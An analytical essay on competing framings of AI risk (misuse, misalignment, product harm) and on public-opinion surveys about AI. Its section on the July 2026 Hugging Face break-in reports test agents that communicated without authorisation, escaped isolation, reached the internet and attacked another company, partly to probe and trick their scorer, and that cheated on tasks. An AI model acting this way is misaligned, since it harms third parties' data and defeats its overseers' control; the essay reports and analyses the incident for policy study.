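Victims of product harm can already describe what happened to them. Courts know how to examine witnesses and company documents, and a company that may have to pay damages has a reason to fix its product whatever it believes about AGI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for ordinary institutions in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity, whose effects took decades to spread because people and organisations had to change how they worked. They argue that societies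 have time to adapt and that policy should aim mainly at resilience. They also worry about inequality and concentrated power, so they do not treat every AI risk as a product defect.

Their argument depends partly on a forecast of how soon advanced AI will arrive and spread. *AI 2027* describes a scenario of very rapid progress. In a joint essay later in 2025, they and several of its authors agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon, but the two groups still disagreed about whether that was likely.

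Liability law mostly works after harm has occurred, and it requires a defendant who can pay and surviving claimants to receive the money. No company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions. Complaints are also an uneven source of evidence, because users see only part of what can go wrong. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 960 Americans, found that people widely recognised faults in an AI system's output but often missed those in its developers' design and release choices.

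### Harms that fit none of the three

Shah and colleagues add two more areas of risk but set both aside. One is mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing it. In their example, an AI system running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. They think mistakes can be handled by ordinary safety engineering and are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm.

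The other is structural risk, which arises from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, so correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm. One respondent to Field's survey gave the examples of fake news slowly undermining a common view of the world and automation gradually increasing inequality. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks because a developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions. That is reasonable for a technical research plan, but a government that adopted the same scope would leave problems such as inequality unaddressed.

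Official classifications divide AI risk differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable products and loss of control over AI, so misalignment and many product defects fall into the same category. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most capable models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

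The code calls these risks "systemic", which in EU law means large-scale risks from the most capable models. The IRGC uses the word for risks deeply embedded in society, and unemployment caused by AI would fit that meaning better than the four risks on the EU's list do. In Renn's terms, the list is a selection rule that officials agreed in advance. Developers also have to look for other risks, but they are likely to study those four most carefully.

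### Whether the camps differ on goals or on evidence

Renn's two conditions for agreement were a shared goal and a shared reading of the evidence. The camps in the AI dispute are closer on goals than their quarrels suggest, since all of them want to prevent deaths. They differ more in their rules for selecting which harms to consider. A single suicide falls below Shah and colleagues' threshold of severe harm. A court that awards damages needs an identifiable victim, so it cannot consider an extinction that has not happened.

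Having two people accept each other's estimates for the sake of argument can show why they disagree. Suppose a consumer lawyer would prioritize preventing extinction if she believed its probability was 10 percent, and a safety researcher would prioritize chatbot harms if he believed it was one in a billion. Then they disagree about evidence. With less extreme numbers, they may still differ in values. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, and two people could accept that figure but disagree about whether the risk should take priority over a smaller harm that is certain.

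For his survey, Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had papers at a leading conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, that future AI would have no goals of its own, and that people could always turn it off. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

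| Statement (abridged) | All who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
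| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The groups broadly share the goal of avoiding a catastrophe. People in industry rejected the idea that safety work is a waste of time even more firmly than the safety researchers did. The groups disagree most about how large the danger is and whether an off switch would work, which are largely questions of evidence.

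Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But people who are already worried may read more about the subject. The correlation between knowing another central term, "instrumental convergence", and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variance. When Field gave participants a short text to read, including some strong warnings, their opinions hardly changed.

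Values and evidence also seem to mix, as Renn warned they could. People who wanted AGI soon tended to believe that they could turn it off, averaging 3.4, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. The survey cannot show whether the belief led to the preference or the reverse.

The sample is a serious limitation. Only about 10 percent of those invited responded, and people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. Safety researchers made up 9.3 percent of the sample, and their average scores are consistent with a group of just seven people. Field also asked mainly about misalignment, so his results show little about how much either cluster worries about criminals or defective products, although one respondent wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

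### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

People who emphasise product harm often object that talk of extinction distracts from harm that is already happening. If attention is limited, a frightening but speculative danger could draw attention away from biased hiring software or chatbots that give bad medical advice.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three online experiments that tested this with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

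This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, because the researchers assigned the headlines at random and had a large sample. But the experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines. A parliament with one afternoon for AI, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose which risks to address. To test for distraction in such institutions, researchers would have to follow hearings, laws and grants over several years.

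### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, meaning they could use tools and take many steps without human direction. OpenAI had meant to keep them offline and separate from one another, but many of them found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

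OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

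The event is a poor example of **misuse**. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but only within the test, and nobody told them to break into another company. People who worry about misuse can still learn from it, since a criminal could ask agents to do the same thing. OpenAI predicts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities.

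Under this reading, one response is to keep such models away from attackers, and another is to give them to defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI argued that such models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". The two responses are hard to combine because a developer cannot always tell a defender from an attacker.

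The event fits **misalignment** much better, and OpenAI describes it that way. The company blames four patterns: agents cheated on tasks to get a better score, persisted on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without authorisation, and adopted goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident.

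Accounts of the motive differ somewhat. Hugging Face thought the intruders wanted the answers to the test, and OpenAI also names the search for solutions as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many agents already had a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, and the attack did not improve their scores.

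On either account, the agents pursued something OpenAI had not intended. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task and then joined it, which fits Shah and colleagues' requirement that the system act knowingly. There is less evidence that the agents were plotting against people, since Greenblatt (2026) reports, in a shorter summary with the same title, that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

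OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, added that it might be the last one people get. On this reading, the remedies are closer monitoring of the agents' reasoning and stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's life. OpenAI has promised both.

**As product harm**, the event is a case of a company running a dangerous test carelessly. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and calls the attack entirely foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its precautions. No court has yet tested these allegations.

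Parts of OpenAI's own account support the state. The company deliberately ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. The people who saw the warning sign did not get its meaning across to those who could act on it, which is a problem Renn would recognise.

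California's legal grounds are unfair business practices and public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares). These grounds make sense because the case does not fit the ordinary idea of a product well. The model chiefly responsible was for internal research only, so no customer had bought it, and Hugging Face was a bystander. The EU's directive would help little in such a case because it compensates individuals, not companies. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would not have helped either, because the harm came before anyone outside OpenAI could adopt the model.

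According to Xinhua, the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, any profits from them, and up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company of this size. They could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The court orders would probably matter more than the penalties, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

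The misalignment and product readings conflict less than the complaint's language suggests. California argues that the models behave unpredictably and can act deceptively, and it treats this as a reason for stronger precautions. OpenAI has promised both better isolation and better alignment. The attack depended on both the weak isolation and the agents' aims, since securely isolated agents could not have reached Hugging Face and agents with different aims would not have tried. Further evidence about July 2026 therefore cannot show which was the "real" cause. In Renn's terms, this is largely interpretative ambiguity, because both sides accept most of the same facts but read them differently.

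The choice still affects who pays and who has to change. If the cause is an unsolved scientific problem, OpenAI looks like a company that ran into it early and reported it. Its spokesman told reporters that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If the cause is carelessness, that statement is almost an admission, since OpenAI knew of the challenge and ran the test anyway.

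The spokesman's remark can also be read as pointing to a structural problem. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Competition may push each company to test quickly, and a judgment against one would not change that for the others. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) instead describes the event as a "massive" data breach, which first raises the question of whose data the agents took.

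The framings have already affected which evidence exists. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and reasoned, the kind of evidence needed to study motives. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how effective the safeguards were or how well the company had investigated, both of which a court would ask about in a negligence case. California asked for company records and complains that OpenAI supplied mostly public information and redacted messages.

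METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers examine the worst ones, focusing on the agents' motives and how training produced them. In a pre-assessment, California's questions about safeguards and management would belong in the same inquiry. The researchers took no payment from OpenAI and stand by their conclusions, but the company chose the dates they covered and could remove non-public information from their report. A public body with the power to demand records could set a wider scope.

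## What is known about public concern over AI

The dispute over misuse, misalignment and product harm has mostly involved companies, researchers, officials and lawyers. A concern assessment of AI would study the concerns of the rest of the public. It is unclear whether any public body has carried out a full one, but universities, pollsters and campaigners have collected much of the material needed, mainly in the United States and Germany.

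### National surveys in 2026

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that recruited participants at random. In every survey, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In the Pew Research Center (2026) survey, people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by more than five to one.

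The table gives two of these results and adds two polls from September: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an AP-NORC Center poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Only the question in quotation marks is in its original wording.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
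| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 53% harm, 34% good |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | How fast is AI developing in the United States? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
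| Ipsos, 9–13 October | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

The answers a survey offers affect its results. Only 9 percent gave the positive answer when Pew offered a middle option, but 34 percent did when Quinnipiac asked only about harm or good. YouGov (2026) let people choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI, and more chose "cautious" (54 percent) than "concerned" (47 percent).

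Question wording also affects the trend. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023 and has hardly moved since. Yet Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share expecting more harm than good rose 11 points to 55 percent between April 2025 and March 2026. Both could be right, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 can become much more worried without changing their answer to Pew.

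The gap between the parties depends on the question too. Democrats were 7 points more likely than Republicans to be more concerned than excited (56 to 49 percent), but 22 points more likely to think AI is developing too fast (76 to 54 percent). In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious. Worry is common in both parties, but an assessor who used only Pew's question about concern and excitement would underestimate how much they differ.

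### Ratings by the public and by AI researchers

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), a German study, used the psychometric approach to compare 1,100 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. They judged how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall ("value"). The researchers put all the ratings on a scale from −100 to 100.

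| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Average risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Average benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Average value | −19.7 | −4.0 |
| Change in value per 10 points of risk | −3.6 | −2.0 |
| Change in value per 10 points of benefit | +7.0 | +6.2 |
| Variance in value explained by both | 82% | 55% |

The experts saw less risk than the public did and gave it less weight. Benefit counted about twice as much as risk in the public's overall judgement and about three times as much in the experts'. A campaign that only reassured people about safety might therefore change their opinion less than one that showed them a benefit, although a survey at one point in time cannot establish cause.

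*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the German public's answers, averaged the ratings for each statement instead of for each person. Risk and benefit ratings then explained about 96 percent of the variance in value ratings. Averaging tends to strengthen such correlations, and "useful" and "positive" are nearly the same judgement, so neither figure shows that the researchers have found almost everything that matters to people.

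Individual statements are more informative than the overall averages. In the next table, the public's rating comes first in each pair.

| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood | Risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 / −76 | 42 / 31 | −43 / −81 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 / −24 | 57 / 44 | −46 / −51 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 / 57 | 49 / 46 | −34 / 3 |
| supervises our private life | 56 / 61 | 67 / 65 | −51 / −67 |
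| drives cars independently | 69 / 60 | 36 / −11 | 4 / 50 |

The experts were more negative than the public about some things, such as AI supervising private life. But only about 25 experts rated each statement, compared with about 230 members of the public. An expert average could easily be 20 points off by chance, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

The public's answers about extinction are also odd. Hardly anyone can think it would be useful for AI to destroy humanity, yet the public's average rating for usefulness was −29, compared with −76 for the experts. Many people probably answered near the middle out of haste or because the statement seemed absurd to them. This could account for part of the gap on extinction, but it cannot explain why the public thought losing control of AI was more likely than not while the experts thought it was unlikely.

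*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier American survey, from October 2023, of 118 machine learning researchers and 396 registered voters. It covered 18 possible harms, from biased hiring to extinction. Unlike in the German study, respondents rated separately how likely each harm was in the next decade or two and how severe it would be. Voters rated both likelihood and severity higher than the researchers did. The two groups broadly agreed on the order of the harms, rating catastrophes such as the collapse of civilisation as less likely but more severe than economic or ethical harms.

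Fewer than 2 percent of the 8,000 experts the researchers emailed completed the survey. The researchers also weighted the voters' answers so heavily to match the electorate that the sample was about as informative as a random sample of 140 people. The direction of the gap is fairly well supported, since the German study also found a gap in the same direction, but its size is not.

Brauner and colleagues suggest that experts worry less because they are more familiar with AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave open whether the voters are too alarmed or the experts are too complacent, perhaps because the experts' own work may contribute to the risks. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make a researcher an expert on job markets or terrorism, so neither group has expertise on many of these questions.

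### Familiarity and understanding

A concern assessor could sort this evidence under HM Treasury's six indicators, starting with familiarity. In a March survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 51 percent of Americans had used AI tools to research a topic, up from 37 percent in April 2025. One in five had used them for medical advice, and 27 percent had never used them. This is good evidence that experience of AI is common but uneven. It does not show familiarity with the hazards, because someone can ask a chatbot for recipes every day without any first-hand experience of an AI system escaping human control.

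The survey by Li and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on understanding. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one scenario, a user asks for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy. Some participants had to suggest what might go wrong, while others also read that Waso had recommended a cereal containing nuts.

Of those who had to suggest a problem, 28 percent mentioned poor output and 27 percent mentioned invented facts. Few mentioned malicious use or how developers collect data. However, most scenarios asked people to imagine themselves as the user, which may have kept them from thinking about criminals. The sample was also unusual in that 93 percent already used generative AI. The few non-users raised data collection more often, so a sample of the whole population might raise different problems.

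The scenarios also drew out worries that general questions had missed. When asked about AI's overall impact, people who saw a downside often mentioned lost jobs, environmental damage or a decline in creativity. They also thought of injuries, legal trouble and punishment at work or school when given a specific situation. An assessor who asks only about "AI" may therefore hear mainly about topics in the news.

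### Equity and dread

Most of the evidence on equity is about jobs. About 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that protecting workers should be a high priority for the government. One of them, a truck driver in Minnesota, said he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down his interstate day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the German study, the public and the experts gave almost the same risk rating to AI destroying many jobs. But the public thought this outcome was clearly bad while the experts were neutral, a difference that better figures on job losses would not settle.

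This is still weak evidence on fairness. Answers to a question about jobs do not show who people think would gain from the change, whether they think the losers deserve compensation, or whether they would accept the losses if everyone shared the profits.

There is plenty of evidence about dread, but it is hard to interpret. The 73 percent who are concerned about human survival include people who are only "somewhat" concerned, which could mean anything from a passing thought to a real expectation. The German participants rated misuse by criminals (68) and supervision of private life (67) as riskier for them personally than the destruction of humanity (42). A single rating of "risk" can combine likelihood and severity, so they may have rated extinction lower because they thought it was unlikely.

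None of these questions measures dread in the sense of visceral fear. An assessor would need to ask how often people think about AI, whether it keeps them awake and what exactly they picture. Interviews would be better for this than another poll.

Age is only a limited guide to how much people worry about AI. Older Germans saw somewhat more risk in AI, but age and gender together explained only about 4 percent of the variance in perceived risk. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) shows that young adults in the United States are becoming more concerned and less excited about AI.

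### Control and trust

HM Treasury's control indicator is about people's control over their own exposure to a risk, but AI surveys mostly cover humanity's ability to control AI. There is strong evidence of public concern about the latter. About 8 in 10 Americans, with similar shares of Republicans and Democrats, want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. So misuse worries more people than misalignment, at least when those are the choices. The question did not offer product harm, such as a chatbot harming a teenager, as an option, so it cannot show how many people would rank that first.

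There is much less evidence about personal control. People can choose not to use a chatbot, but they may have no say in whether an employer uses AI to screen their job application. A useful survey would ask where people think they encounter AI, whether they could refuse it, and what they would lose by refusing.

There is strong evidence that public trust in AI companies is mostly low. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Trust in politicians was also low. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest split almost evenly between Democrats, Republicans and other answers.

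People still want someone to deal with the harms of AI. In Li and colleagues' survey, 49 percent said governments and regulators should do so, and 47 percent said AI companies should. Most of the voters in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2023 study preferred international bodies and treaties, while about a quarter chose companies. Respondents could name several parties in the first survey but only one in the second.

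*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to examine how trust relates to support for regulation. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of wanting to slow AI development or ban its most advanced forms. Support for a slowdown was lower among people who trusted AI companies and higher among those who trusted the government.

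The finding about government should be read with care because, on its own, the government measure had almost no correlation with support for a slowdown (−0.05). The link appeared only when the analysis controlled for trust in companies, trust in AI itself and other differences between people. In addition, two of the measure's three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and someone can believe they do without trusting them to use that power well.

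### Organised pressure and general opinion

As with the villagers beside the sprayed fields, an assessor of mobilisation potential should record worry and organised pressure separately.

Claims Journal reported that in November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI companies in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit is evidence of organised opposition, but it does not measure how many people agree. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many Americans share the nonprofits' concern, but probably only a minority want a complete halt.

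Campaigners also use public opinion to apply pressure. In January 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) surveyed 2,830 likely voters in contested congressional districts through online panels. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network then cited voters' views as a reason to pass AI legislation "now". The poll may be accurate, but an assessor should treat its publication as part of a campaign and check the results against surveys by organisations with no position on the legislation.

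According to Education Week, New York City announced a ban on generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools in September 2026, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all pupils. These were decisions by public authorities rather than protests against them. Parents may have pressed for the bans, but officials may also have acted on their own view of how children learn. To find out, an assessor would have to look at school board minutes, letters and surveys of parents from before the decisions.

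Data centres may have more potential to mobilise the wider public. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65 percent of Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed one in their community, with 72 percent citing electricity costs and 64 percent water use. Ortutay and Sanders write that data centres became prominent in major races before the midterm elections. Unlike a model, a data centre has a site, neighbours and usually a local decision that people can contest. But people who object to higher electricity bills are not necessarily afraid of AI, and they might be satisfied if the data centre were built elsewhere.

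Evidence is missing on what ordinary people have done about their concerns over AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall before a hearing on AI safety, but one photograph is not evidence of a trend. Pollsters could ask whether people have attended a meeting, written to a representative or changed their vote because of AI, and repeat the questions every few months to see whether worry is turning into action.

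### What a briefing or a citizens' panel adds

Surveys have particular trouble with a technology that changes as fast as AI, because the meaning of a question can change over time. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. Someone who answered in 2026 may have been thinking of a chatbot, a self-driving car or the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The rise in concern since 2021 could reflect a change in people's attitudes, in AI itself or in the wording, and the percentages cannot separate these.

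The effect of a single event is also hard to measure. The share of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI was 55 percent in March, before the break-in, and 53 percent in September, after it. The break-in may have had little effect on public opinion, or it may have increased fears of losing control of AI without changing what people expected from AI in their daily lives.

One remedy is to inform people before asking for their views, so that they have at least some common information when they answer. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland did this in an online questionnaire that described the benefits of AI and then the concerns. The briefing covered long-term or hypothetical dangers, such as attackers using AI to take down energy grids, and some experts' worries about highly intelligent systems.

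The briefing also frames the issue through its choice and order of concerns. In February 2026, the Program for Public Consultation (2026) surveyed 2,509 people nationally, but recruited them from commercial online panels rather than at random. Its results show what people think after a briefing, not what the public thinks now, and each respondent still answers alone.

The organisers of a citizens' panel draw a few dozen people by lot, usually in proportions that match the population, and give them several days to question specialists who disagree with one another. The members then discuss the issue and write recommendations with their reasons. A resident who arrives wanting to stop AI might leave wanting independent tests and a right to refuse automated decisions, and a regulator would learn far more from that than from another survey answer of "very concerned". The members can also reject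 the question they were given, for example by asking why a panel on catastrophic risk should not consider jobs.

A panel cannot replace a survey. With 40 members, a vote could differ from the population's view by 15 points through chance alone, and the organisers can influence the outcome by choosing the speakers. They could reduce both problems by publishing the speakers' names in advance, letting members call their own witnesses, and putting the final recommendations to a large random sample.
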